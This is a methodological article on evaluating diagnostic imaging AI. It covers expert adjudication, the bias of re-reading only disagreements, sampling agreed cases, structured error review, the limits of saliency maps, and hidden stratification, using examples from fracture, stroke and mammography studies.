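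The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) ranks study designs. It advises investigators to apply the best available reference standard to every patient if they can. If that is impractical, they should apply it to some patients and correct the figures statistically. If no standard exists, an expert panel may construct one, ideally before the study begins. If none of these is possible, investigators should report only how often the new test agrees with the old one, and should not call the results sensitivity and specificity.

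### How often the model turns out to be right

Results vary widely among recent studies that re-read disputed cases. Brin and colleagues found that the AI was right in 12 of 17 disagreements. The radiologists had been examining hearts rather than looking for clots in the lungs, and all ten emboli they missed were in the smaller branches of the arteries. Huang and colleagues found that CT confirmed 7 of 11 fractures that the AI had reported and the radiologist had not. They selected those 11 from 1,357 apparent false positives, partly because a CT was available, so the result is weak evidence about the rest.

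The share of disagreements in which the model is right also depends on who the human reader is. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), a study from Singapore, the AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants, 63% of those with senior residents and 67% of those with junior residents.

When the model disagrees with experienced readers who are looking for the disease in question, the model is usually wrong. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) covers children with brittle bones. At least five radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances, and the AI was right in ten of them. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026) compares the two on emergency head scans. None of the AI's 101 false alarms turned out to be a bleed that the attending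 radiologist had missed, but the AI did find six of the 12 bleeds that residents had missed.

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026) had the lowest share of label errors. The AI and the original report differed on 546 of 650 scans, and the thoracic radiologist who reviewed them agreed with the report in all but two. Many of the disagreements concerned the size, number or location of nodules rather than their presence. Shares across studies range from under 1% to about 70%, so investigators cannot rely on another study's rate of label error and have to re-read their own cases.

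### Adjudication step by step

Adjudication starts with choosing the experts, often a panel of three. *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, a study of fainting, used a cardiologist, a neurologist and an internist from outside the research team.

The investigators should then give the experts the image and the clinical information, but not the model's answer or the original label. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, an ear study, withheld from its panel the results of nearly all the tests it was evaluating, because a panel that knows a test's result may use it to make the diagnosis, which would make the test look more accurate than it is. The study also had two separate panels diagnose the same 20 patients to measure how well the panels agreed.

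Experts can sometimes guess the model's answer even when it is hidden. If every case under review is disputed, an expert who sees an apparently normal scan can guess that the model flagged it. Mixing in undisputed cases removes this clue. Shuffling the order also helps. *Taking a closer look* (2026), a trial of a diagnostic app, did this.

Each expert should write down a diagnosis before any discussion. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* describes a pilot in which three experts judged 11 patients with suspected brain disease, first alone and then together. Average agreement rose from 52% to 94%, but their confidence, which started at 85%, did not rise. Some of the added agreement may be deference, and only the written first opinions can show this. In the study by Brin and colleagues, a radiologist with 20 years of experience and a second-year resident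 reached their verdicts in consensus, which may amount to little more than one opinion.

A rule fixed in advance determines when a case is closed. The fainting panel accepted a diagnosis if all three experts gave it, or if two did and the third gave none, and met in person to discuss the remaining cases. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) used a rule that took less expert time for 385 head scans with a possible bleed. One general radiologist reviewed them all and passed only the doubtful ones to a neuroradiologist, so most of the final diagnoses depend on one person.

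Later scans, operations and follow-up can resolve cases where the image is inconclusive. However, someone who knows where a tumour appeared later will find it more easily on the earlier image. Experts can avoid this bias by recording what they see on the image before they look at the later evidence. Their first answer shows whether the disease was visible to them on the image, and their second shows whether the patient had it.

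Some cases remain undecided, and the experts need a category for them. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers. They judged 19 of the earlier images to be truly negative and 8 to show a cancer that the readers had missed. The other 19 showed only minimal signs, and the radiologists would have had to guess if the form had allowed only yes or no. Investigators can calculate accuracy twice, counting the undecided cases first as model errors and then as correct answers. The FDA suggests a similar double calculation when a test itself gives an unclear result.

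### The bias of re-reading only disagreements

Recalculating a model's accuracy after correcting only the labels that adjudication proved wrong can be misleading. Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases, each with the disease either present or absent, and 50 of the labels are wrong. The model errs on 95 of the 950 correctly labelled cases. On the other 50, it gives the same wrong answer as the label 40 times and the correct answer 10 times.

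| | Cases | Model and label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label right, model right | 855 | Agree | Correct |
| Label right, model wrong | 95 | Disagree | Wrong |
| Label wrong, model repeats it | 40 | Agree | Wrong |
| Label wrong, model contradicts it | 10 | Disagree | Correct |

The model agrees with the label in 895 of 1,000 cases, so its apparent accuracy is 89.5%. Both are right in 855 of these cases and both are wrong in 40. The investigators re-read the 105 disagreements and correct the 10 wrong labels among them, which raises the apparent accuracy to 905/1,000, or 90.5%. But the model was right in only 855 + 10 = 865 cases, so its true accuracy is 86.5%. Although the investigators made no mistakes in re-reading, their corrections moved the estimate further from the true accuracy because they didn't check the 40 cases in which the model and the label were both wrong.

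In this example, the corrected accuracy is 90.5% however many of the 50 wrong labels the model repeats. Its true accuracy would be 90.5% if it repeated none of them and 85.5% if it repeated all of them. Re-reading only the cases where the model and the label disagree cannot distinguish between these possibilities. It also leaves 40 of the model's 135 errors out of the failure analysis, because in those cases the model gave the same wrong answer as the label.

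The model and the test labels are likely to share errors when the training and test labels come from the same source. If a hospital's radiologists tend to overlook faint fractures, a model trained on their reports will tend to classify such X-rays as normal, which will match the incorrect test labels.

Long before AI, laboratory scientists faced the same question when they evaluated tests for infections, which often had no perfect standard. They compared a new test with an older one and used a third test to settle disagreements, a method called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. The method had been in use since at least 1984, and the statistician Hadgu criticised it in 1996. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, calculated that the bias usually favours the new test. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a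 New Diagnostic Test*, explained that the problem arises because the new test's result helps decide which patients get a better diagnosis, so the standard is no longer independent of the test.

Alonzo and Pepe illustrated it with data from 324 patients tested for chlamydia, a bacterial infection. Compared with cell culture, a new test had a sensitivity of 20/23, or 87.0%. After a third test settled the ten disagreements, the sensitivity was 24/26, or 92.3%. They then used the third test's results for all the culture-negative specimens, including the 294 that were also negative on the new test, and counted a patient as infected if either culture or the third test was positive. Sensitivity fell to 24/29, or 82.8%. Two of the three additional infections came from the 294 specimens that were negative on both culture and the new test. The other was in a patient who was positive only on culture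 and was added because the definition of infection had changed.

The FDA advises against publishing a matrix corrected in this way. The corrections can only turn disagreements into agreements, so even settling the disputed cases by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement.

AI studies still treat agreement as proof that the label is correct. Brin and colleagues did not re-read the 1,507 scans that both the AI and the report called negative, and they warn that their sensitivity of 100% may be inflated. If only one in 500 of those scans contained an embolus, the system would have found 22 of 25, or 88%. Järlevi and colleagues likewise accepted 3,517 scans as normal because two radiologists and three AI systems agreed. That is much safer than relying on one report and one model, but it still favours the AI systems, because a bleed missed by both radiologists and all three systems would never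 be counted.

The pattern also appears in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (2026), which compares an AI system with radiologists who could consult it. The published rates imply that the AI made 68 errors and the radiologists made 76 among 1,143 cases. The total, 144, equals the number of disagreements, so the AI and the radiologists were never both wrong. That would be surprising when reading X-rays for fractures, but it would be expected if the reference standard had treated every agreement as correct.

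### Sampling the agreements

Re-reading every case would remove the bias, but it is often too expensive. A panel of three would need 3,000 readings for the invented test set, and many thousands for a screening study. This is partly why discrepant analysis stayed in use despite criticism. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, also point out that discrepant analysis isn't always worse than leaving the labels alone. In the invented example, correcting the disagreements brings the figure closer to the truth if the model repeats no more than 16 of the 50 wrong labels. But investigators don't know that number unless they re-read some of the cases where the model and the label agree.

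A random sample of the agreements is enough to expose the gap. Suppose the investigators re-read all 105 disagreements and 200 of the 895 agreements. They should expect to find about nine cases in the sample in which model and label were both wrong. Each sampled case stands for 895/200 cases, so the estimated number of hidden errors is

9 × 895/200 ≈ 40.

Subtracting these from the 905 apparently correct answers leaves an estimated 865 that are truly correct. By chance, the sample could be slightly better or worse than the full set. The Wilson interval for 9 in 200 runs from 2.4% to 8.3%, which puts the true accuracy between about 83% and 88%, below the apparent 90.5%. This check took 305 re-readings instead of 1,000.

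The statistical literature has several versions of this design. The FDA describes one that re-tests all disagreements and a random sample of agreements. Hawkins and colleagues sample every cell of the matrix. In their invented example of 3,000 specimens, re-testing 200 from each of the four cells estimates sensitivity as precisely as about 1,450 tests without sampling by cell. For the chlamydia data, Alonzo and Pepe calculated that re-testing only half of the agreed negatives would increase the standard error of the sensitivity by 15%. They also note that estimating only the positive predictive value doesn't require re-testing the agreed negatives, since it depends only on patients whom the test flagged.

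Agreed negatives are the hardest group to sample when disease is rare. If Järlevi and colleagues had re-read 300 of their 3,517 and found no bleed, the rate of missed bleeds could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, or about 35 bleeds. Adding those to the 176 known ones could lower the best system's sensitivity from 90% to 75%. It is better to sample more heavily where a miss is most likely, such as among scans that scored just below the operating threshold, and to give each of those scans a correspondingly smaller weight.

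A team that can re-read only the cases where the model and the label disagree can still report them honestly by publishing what it finds and leaving the original sensitivity and specificity unchanged. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handled its discordant results this way. The team can then send only the confirmed model errors to case review.

Another option is to assume a range of label error rates and recalculate the matrix for each, as *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* (2026) does for stroke detection on head scans. This needs no re-reading, but it assumes that labels are no more likely to be wrong in cases where the model is wrong. In the invented example, someone who made this assumption and knew that 5% of the labels were wrong would adjust the apparent 89.5% to 93.9%, which is further from the true 86.5% than any other figure so far.

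## Reviewing the misclassified cases one by one

After the label check, investigators have a list of cases that the model itself got wrong. In a case review, clinicians examine these one at a time and note what might have misled the model. Liu and colleagues call this exploratory error analysis, and recommend looking for features that the errors share and for errors that would surprise a clinician. The review needs no special software, but its results depend heavily on which cases the reviewers see and how they record their impressions.

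### Which cases to review

Reviewers can examine every error if there are a few dozen. If there are hundreds, they need a random sample. When a failure mode causes a share f of the errors, the chance that at least one example turns up among n randomly chosen errors is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a failure mode accounts for 10% of errors, the chance of seeing at least one example is 34% when reviewing 4 errors and 96% when reviewing 30. The table also gives the chance of seeing at least two, because one example is rarely enough to make anyone suspect a pattern.

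| Share of all errors | At least one among 4 | At least two among 4 | At least one among 30 | At least two among 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 18% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 10% | 34% | 5% | 96% | 82% |
| 5% | 19% | 1% | 79% | 45% |

A sample of 30 errors is good for noticing a common failure mode but gives only a rough estimate of its share of all errors. If 3 of the 30 have the same cause, the 95% Wilson interval for that cause's share runs from about 3% to 26%.

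The formula applies only to random samples. Researchers who pick a few images by hand for a paper may prefer errors with a neat explanation, or errors that any doctor might have made. The chance that their images include a given failure mode is then unknown, and could be zero no matter how many they print.

False negatives and false positives need separate samples because one kind usually outnumbers the other. In the Danish mammography study by Kühl and colleagues, the system missed 760 cancers at its higher threshold and raised roughly 5,700 false alarms. A random sample of 30 from the combined list would contain only three or four missed cancers.

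The two kinds of error also tend to have different causes. The neck fracture study *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* examined all 14 of its false positives and all 15 of its false negatives. Wear and tear of the spine accounted for six of the false positives, older fractures for three and image artefacts for three. Nine of the 15 missed fractures had not shifted out of place, and the other six had shifted only slightly.

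### Why reviewers also need correct cases

A feature that is common among errors may be just as common among correct answers. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by drawing two random samples from Norwegian screening mammograms that two AI models had both placed in the top 5% for risk. One sample contained 120 of 252 eligible examinations of women who remained free of cancer for up to six years. The other contained 120 of 340 examinations in which screening had found cancer.

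Among the false positives, calcifications (tiny calcium deposits) were the only visible feature at the marked spot in 72% of examinations for one model and 68% for the other. They were also the only feature in 25% of the correctly flagged cancers, so making the models ignore calcifications to reduce false positives could have caused new misses. The shape of the deposits distinguished the groups better. About three quarters of the calcifications in the false positives were amorphous, meaning too small or hazy to have a clear shape, compared with a quarter of those in the cancers.

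In this comparison, the two radiologists reviewed each sample separately and knew which one contained the cancers, which may have influenced how they described a doubtful deposit. It is safer to shuffle errors and correct cases together and hide the outcome, as in adjudication.

Martiniussen and colleagues also showed how much reviewers' verdicts depend on what they can see. For half of the cancer-free sample, the radiologists had the woman's earlier mammograms and judged 93% of the examinations to be normal. For the other half, they did not have the earlier mammograms and judged only 58% to be normal. A false alarm therefore looks less justified to a reviewer who has information the model lacked. The two-step reading used in adjudication, in which reviewers open the full record only after giving a first verdict, also helps with this problem.

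### Recording causes so that others can count them

Free-text notes are a reasonable start, but they are hard to count. In *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, radiologists often described missed findings as "subtle", "small" or "doubtful". "Small" becomes useful when someone measures the finding. In the neck fracture study, for example, seven missed fractures were 1–5 mm long and eight were 6–10 mm. "Subtle" is harder to use because a reviewer may choose the word partly because the model missed the finding.

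To turn such notes into counts, reviewers define a list of categories and assign each case to every category that fits. Gökçen, Kuşdoğan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-5 in Detecting and Localizing Acute Ischemic Stroke*. They showed GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, brain scans of 110 patients with a stroke and 110 without. It recognised every stroke but also reported a stroke in 18 of the patients without one.

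Two emergency physicians, a radiologist and a neurologist read the 18 false reports and derived four categories from them. They settled the definitions and the rules for borderline cases before any formal coding. The two emergency physicians then coded all 18 reports independently, and the whole group resolved their disagreements. A report could belong to more than one category:

| Category | Reports (of 18) |
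|---|---|
| Took an artefact or a normal bright area for a stroke | 13 |
| Took old damage for a new stroke | 5 |
| Used a term or made a statement that the images could not support | 14 |
| Invented a cause for the stroke or gave a diagnosis without due caution | 7 |
| None of these | 2 |

In 12 of the 18 cases, the model misread a bright area in the lower back part of the skull, where this type of scan is prone to artefacts. Someone reviewing only a few sample images could easily have missed this pattern. However, the investigators had deliberately withheld the companion images that radiologists use to tell a real stroke from such an artefact. The model might make fewer of these errors with the full scan, so the counts describe its performance only under the conditions of the test.

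The study team did not keep the physicians' separate codes, so it could not calculate how often they had agreed before the discussion. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether another pair of physicians would have produced similar counts. Gökçen and colleagues helpfully state that their categories describe the content of the reports and do not imply a mechanism. A second reviewer can check whether the model called a bright artefact a stroke, but the explanation that it never learned about artefacts is a hypothesis that needs an experiment.

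A Korean mammography study led by Ok Hee Woo examined why an AI system missed 154 of 1,097 invasive cancers, as Madden Yee reports in *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses*. Three radiologists who did not know which cancers the system had missed first judged whether each cancer was visible enough to act on. Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers* reports that 95 of the missed cancers were "actionable" in this sense. Reviewers who knew about the misses then attributed 56 cases to overlapping dense tissue, 22 to a position outside the usual mammary zone, 12 to architectural distortion (tissue pulled out of shape without a distinct lump) and 5 to amorphous calcifications.

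These four numbers add up to 95, so each actionable miss apparently received a single reason. The counts therefore don't show where reasons overlapped. If a cancer at the edge of the breast also lay behind dense tissue, the reviewers had to choose one reason. The 56 cases alone don't prove that dense tissue makes a miss more likely, because the system also finds cancers in dense breasts. But the comparison with detected cancers suggests that it does, according to RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*.

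Reviewers should also record the model's other findings for each patient. In the chest X-ray study, the system missed 38 opacities (areas of abnormal whiteness in the lung), but it flagged the X-ray as abnormal in 25 of those cases. A radiologist who opens a flagged X-ray may notice the opacity, but the system would have given no warning in the other 13 cases.

### Separating surprising errors from understandable ones

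A competent doctor might also have made some of the errors, but others would surprise any doctor. Listing the surprising errors separately is useful, even if there are only a few. Doctors expect a model to miss faint fractures and may check for them, but they are less likely to look for an obvious fracture after a negative result. Surprising errors are also the best clue that the model relies on something other than what a doctor looks at.

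Reviewers who already know the diagnosis are poor judges of how surprising an error is, so it is fairer to use the answers of readers who did not know it. In the neck fracture study, the first two radiologists had disagreed with each other on 10 of the AI system's 29 errors, which makes those 10 understandable. The other 19 deserve a closer look because both radiologists had independently reached the correct answer.

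*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* used a larger group of seven readers. Of the 76 AI errors that at least five readers contradicted, 52 were missed fractures and 24 were false alarms. All seven readers contradicted the AI on 26 of the 76, and a reviewer with little time could start with those.

Investigators can also compare the model's errors with ordinary care to choose which cases to review. *Dual site external validation of artificial intelligence-enabled treatment monitoring* evaluated a system that judges whether neovascular age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, is active. The system made 99 errors over 521 pairs of clinic visits, and the investigators reviewed the images from the 57 cases that ordinary care had judged correctly. This focuses the review on harm that replacing clinicians with the system would cause.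 It leaves out the 42 errors that clinicians also made, though those patients could benefit from a better model too.

Reviewers can also record the model's score next to the cause of each error and see whether the two are related. A slightly lower operating threshold would have caught a missed cancer that scored just below the current one. Catching an obvious cancer that the model scored close to zero would require a threshold so low that it would produce a great many false alarms.

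### What a figure of misclassified images should state

Images of errors are valuable for teaching, because a written category such as "overlapping shadow" means little until one has seen an example. The pictorial review *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* shows how nipples, shoulder blades and blood vessels seen end-on can cause an AI system to raise a false alarm. Such pictures establish that a kind of error occurs, but readers need more information to judge how often.

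A caption should state how the researchers chose the images, how many errors they chose from and what each image represents. Järlevi and colleagues print several false alarms from software that looks for bleeding in the brain, and describe them in the caption as "often easily dismissible by human readers". "Often" might mean 60% or 95% of false alarms, which would have very different consequences for a busy emergency department. A count by radiologists who did not know the diagnosis would have provided the actual percentage.

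Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used a precise rule to choose an image of a correct answer. They measured how strongly the model's evidence was concentrated in the chest and, from the correctly flagged lesions that a radiologist had also outlined, printed the case closest to the median of all correct flags. Readers therefore know that the image is typical by a stated measure. The same approach would work for errors. For example, a caption might read, "These four images were drawn at random from 38 missed cancers. Two reviewers attributed 21 of the 38 to overlapping tissue, as in the first two images."

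### The hip fracture audit

The hip fracture detector discussed in earlier sections comes from *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022), an early example of how to combine case review with ordinary testing. The investigators had trained it on 45,786 X-rays of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. They tested it on 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without, all from emergency patients who were not in the training data.

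The detector did better than five radiologists who read the same images, with an AUC of 0.994 compared with their 0.969. Part of this lead came from the scoring rule, which counted a radiologist's answer as positive only if it was "definitely fracture". When the investigators also counted hesitant fracture answers as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

At its operating threshold of 0.62, the detector missed nine fractures and produced one false positive. (The article's text misprints this as "nine false negatives and one false negative", but the reported specificity of 99.5% corresponds to one false positive among 200 hips.) The investigators first checked predefined groups, such as age bands and types of fracture, and found nothing alarming. The detector had a lower AUC than the radiologists in only one group, a set of nine subtle fractures.

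A radiologist then looked at all ten errors and noticed that several of the hips had abnormal bones or joints. The investigators went back to all 400 images and labelled every hip with such an abnormality, whether or not the detector had got it right. They found six, each with either Paget's disease (a disorder that thickens and deforms bone) or a severely misshapen head of the femur.

| Hips | Cases | Missed fractures | False alarms | Error rate |
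|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal bone or joint | 6 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| All others | 394 | 7 | 0 | 1.8% |
| Total | 400 | 9 | 1 | 2.5% |

Without the relabelling, the radiologist would have known only that three of ten errors involved abnormal bones. That would have meant little if 30% of all the hips had been abnormal. Among the abnormal hips, the detector missed two of three fractures and flagged one of three intact hips as fractured.

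With only six such hips, the true error rate among them is very uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval for three errors in six runs from about 19% to 81%, though even the lower limit is far above the overall error rate of 2.5%. If the ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 hips, a given group of six would have included three or more of them only about once in 4,600 times. That figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence because the radiologist picked out this group after seeing the errors and could have noticed many other features instead, so confirming the pattern would take new cases.

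Oakden-Rayner and colleagues anticipate the objection that findings from so few cases, read by one person, are not statistically reliable. They reply that an audit is meant to discover possible sources of unexpectedly poor performance, not to demonstrate a robust effect. This is a good defence of the method, because a hospital does not need proof to take precautions while it collects more examples. But it doesn't justify quoting the 50% as the detector's error rate in patients with Paget's disease.

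The review also turned up a surprising error, a missed fracture whose broken parts had clearly moved apart. The earlier group analysis had not revealed it, since the detector's AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. An AUC averages over thousands of pairs of hips, so one badly scored fracture can leave the rounded value unchanged. The radiologist found no obvious pattern in the other six misses. The supplement shows all nine missed fractures, so readers do not have to worry about selective examples.

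Besides being small, the audit relied on a single radiologist to review the errors, so there was no second opinion on which bones counted as abnormal. The balanced test set also affected the kinds of errors available for review. The 400 hips came from a larger set of 4,577, of which 14% had a fracture. At that prevalence, the investigators report a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 99.1%. In the larger set, those rates would correspond to about 35 missed fractures and 35 false alarms, but the audit included only one false alarm.

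Finally, the investigators tested the detector on 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them with a fracture. The AUC was still 0.980. At the threshold of 0.62, however, sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, with the detector finding only 30 of the 40 fractures. The interval around that result runs from about 60% to 86%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. Specificity was 100%. When the investigators lowered the threshold to 0.0001, sensitivity rose to 97.4% and specificity fell to 87.8%.

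The detector still ranked most Stanford fractures above the intact hips, but it gave many of them far lower scores than it gave fractures in Adelaide. The investigators concluded that the detector would be clinically unusable at Stanford without a new threshold. Reviewing the Adelaide errors could not have revealed this problem, because it arose only at Stanford. A reviewer who saw the ten missed Stanford fractures without their scores might have looked for a separate cause in each image, although lowering the threshold would have caught most of them.

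### Saliency maps as an aid

During the audit, the radiologist also looked at saliency maps made with a common method called Grad-CAM. These are coloured overlays that mark the parts of an image that contributed most to the model's score. An image network turns the picture into a coarse grid and computes how strongly each learned feature is present in each cell. Grad-CAM weights each feature by how much the score would change if that feature became stronger, adds up the weighted features in each cell, and colours the cells with a positive total.

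In the hip X-rays, the maps tended to highlight the inner edge of the femoral neck, which forms part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that doctors use to check whether a hip is intact. The maps often left out fracture lines on the outer edge, even when the detector was right. In the surprising miss, the outer edge was clearly broken, but the displaced fragments still formed a plausible curve on the inside. The investigators suggested that such a false curve might make the detector mistake a broken hip for an intact one, but added that little can be concluded from a single error. Using the map this way is sensible because it provides a hypothesis that can be tested on other displaced fractures.

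Other studies report more direct benefits. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without Grad-CAM maps and then again with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Because they always saw the maps on the second reading, some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same scan twice. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that the spread of the maps differed between correctly and incorrectly classified blood cell images. It also cautions that a plausible map does not prove that the network used the highlighted region.

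The evidence against relying on maps is stronger. Their quality varies widely between models. In the lung study, the brightest point fell on the lesion in 91% of cases. But in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 randomly chosen Grad-CAM maps from a network that reads three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the correct slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion.

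A map that overlaps the lesion can also mislead. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) explains that this overlap measures agreement with a radiologist's outline, but the model may also depend on other parts of the image. It cites a collection of brain scans in which a model can predict the tumour type from areas outside the tumour.

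The most relevant question for case review is whether reviewers can use a map to identify wrong answers. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with two networks trained on chest X-rays from one American hospital. They used other X-rays from that hospital, as well as X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each answer, they calculated how concentrated the map was in the chest. If correct answers came with sensible maps, this measure should have separated true findings from false alarms.

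Map concentration rarely helped identify false alarms. For one network, its AUC for this task was 0.48 at the original hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. Measuring how far the score lay above the threshold worked better at all three sites. In Hanoi, 57% of this network's flags were false. Keeping only the half with the highest scores relative to the threshold reduced that share to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%. At the original hospital, selecting by map concentration left a slightly higher share of false flags than keeping every flag.

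One reason is that false alarms usually come from something in the chest that resembles disease, so their maps look as sensible as those of correct answers. Another reason applies to a common type of network, including one of the two in this study. Before Grad-CAM discards the negative values, the sum of the map is proportional to the network's score minus a constant. The map therefore shows where the evidence for the score lies, but gives no independent evidence of whether the score is right. The study summarised maps in only one way and did not test how radiologists would use them, so maps might still help in ways it could not measure.

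Saliency maps are also poor at revealing a shortcut that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models with known flaws. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a model learned to estimate bone age from the tag. Investigators could confirm this with the maps if they already suspected the tag and examined images that contained it. The maps were much less effective for a blurred background, which has no clear outline. Some maps also highlighted an artefact that the model did not rely on, so a reviewer could report a flaw that does not exist.

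Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether a model that identified dog breeds was fit for use. Participants who had not heard about possible artefacts failed to detect the flawed models with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. Saliency maps did not help even participants who had been warned. Only a method that tests a named concept, such as "striped pattern", helped them, and only when the artefact was visible. A radiologist searching for an unknown flaw faces much the same problem, although most participants in the study were not doctors reviewing medical images.

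Reviewers should describe the image before they open the saliency map, and treat any explanation they draw from the map as a guess. They can often test the guess by altering the highlighted area and running the model again. If the score barely changes, the area probably mattered little. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) summarises earlier experiments showing that filling an area with a fixed value can distort the result. A grey square on an X-ray, for example, may change the score because the model has never seen one, so it is better to fill the area with something that resembles normal tissue.

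## Testing whether errors cluster in certain patients or images

Suppose a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 scans, and reviewers notice a pacemaker in 30 of the 100. To tell whether errors cluster in scans with pacemakers, the reviewers need to know how many of all 1,000 scans show one. If 300 do, the model errs on 30 of 300 scans with a pacemaker and 70 of 700 without one, which is 10% in both groups. If only 60 do, it errs on half of the scans with a pacemaker and about 7% of the rest, so the link between pacemakers and errors is worth investigating.

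To get this denominator, investigators need to label correct cases as well as errors, but a sample of the correct cases is enough. If they check a random 100 of the 900 correctly classified scans and find 3 pacemakers, they can estimate that about 27 of the 900 have one. The estimated error rate for scans with a pacemaker is then 30/57, or 53%. This estimate is rough because it rests on three scans, but it is precise enough to distinguish 53% from 10%.

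The denominator also has to match the type of error. For missed disease, it is all patients with both the disease and the feature. For false alarms, it is all patients with the feature but not the disease. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a commercial chest X-ray model from Annalise.ai, the investigators' own company, detects badly placed tubes. The model missed ten badly placed breathing tubes, and all ten patients also had a feeding tube or an endoscope in place. The investigators suspect that the second device caused the misses. But many patients on a ventilator have a feeding tube anyway. If 90% of patients with a badly placed breathing tube had a second device, all ten missed patients would have one 35% of the time by chance alone. If only half had one, that would happen about once in a thousand times.

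### Choosing the groups

Liu and colleagues' audit framework sorts subgroups by what suggested testing them. The easiest to test are patient features such as age, sex, ethnicity and hospital, because most studies already list them in their first table. As an example, they reprint results for a retinal screening system in ten populations. Its specificity was 73.3% in two Singapore studies and 92.2% at an eye hospital in Australia, so people who did not need a referral were more than three times as likely to get a false alarm in the Singapore studies.

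Task features, such as disease subtype, scanner type and traces of earlier treatment, take more work. Clinicians choose them from what they know of the disease, for instance that a lung nodule can be solid or hazy. Hospital records rarely list these features, so someone has to label them in the test images. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with the groups in which errors would be most harmful.

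The remaining groups, such as the abnormal bones and joints in the hip fracture audit, come from case review, and testing them always requires going back to the full test set.

Groups overlap, so it is easy to attribute errors to the wrong feature. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined models that classify small regions of a mammogram. Architectural distortion raised the risk of a miss even after the investigators adjusted for breast density, race and age. Density affected false alarms but had no significant association with misses. In the Korean mammography study, by contrast, reviewers attributed more than half of the actionable misses to dense tissue. Both findings could be right, since the studies tested different systems on different tasks, but a reviewer cannot separate the effects of features that tend to occur together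 just by looking at an image.

### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) coined the term "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It describes datasets in which a single label covers several unrecorded groups that differ visually or clinically. "Lung cancer", for example, covers both solid and partly solid tumours. A model can do badly on a small group without much effect on its overall score, and that group may be the one with the more dangerous disease, since serious disease is usually rarer than mild disease.

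They tried three ways of finding such groups. One, which they call schema completion, was to label subtypes in advance. A radiologist sorted 643 hip fractures from the Royal Adelaide Hospital by location and appearance. The model's sensitivity was 98.1% overall but 90.0% for the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% for 81 fractures in one part of the femoral neck. Both differences were statistically significant.

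The same method found a larger gap in a second model, which classified X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands as normal or abnormal. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware such as screws, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of the degenerative cases were labelled abnormal in the dataset, so the model had probably learned to classify many of them as normal. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues doubt this failure matters much to patients, because degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

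Their best-known result came from reviewing errors. A radiologist looked through the mistakes of a widely copied model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set for drains and found one in 80%. The overall AUC of 0.87 combined the two figures mentioned earlier, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. The positive predictive value was 90% with a drain and 60% without, though part of that gap only reflects the larger number of cases with drains.

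A drain is a spurious cue because it often appears in images of patients with the disease but is not a sign of it. When such a cue is more common in one group of patients than another, it can also make a model look biased against one of them. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax models perform differently in men and women, and researchers had suspected that anatomy was the cause. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found that in one large dataset, 23.0% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. When they balanced the share of drains between the sexes in the test set, the difference in AUC was no longer significant. An audit that compared only men and women would have found the gap but not its cause, and might have led developers to collect more images of one sex, which earlier work had shown does not remove the gap.

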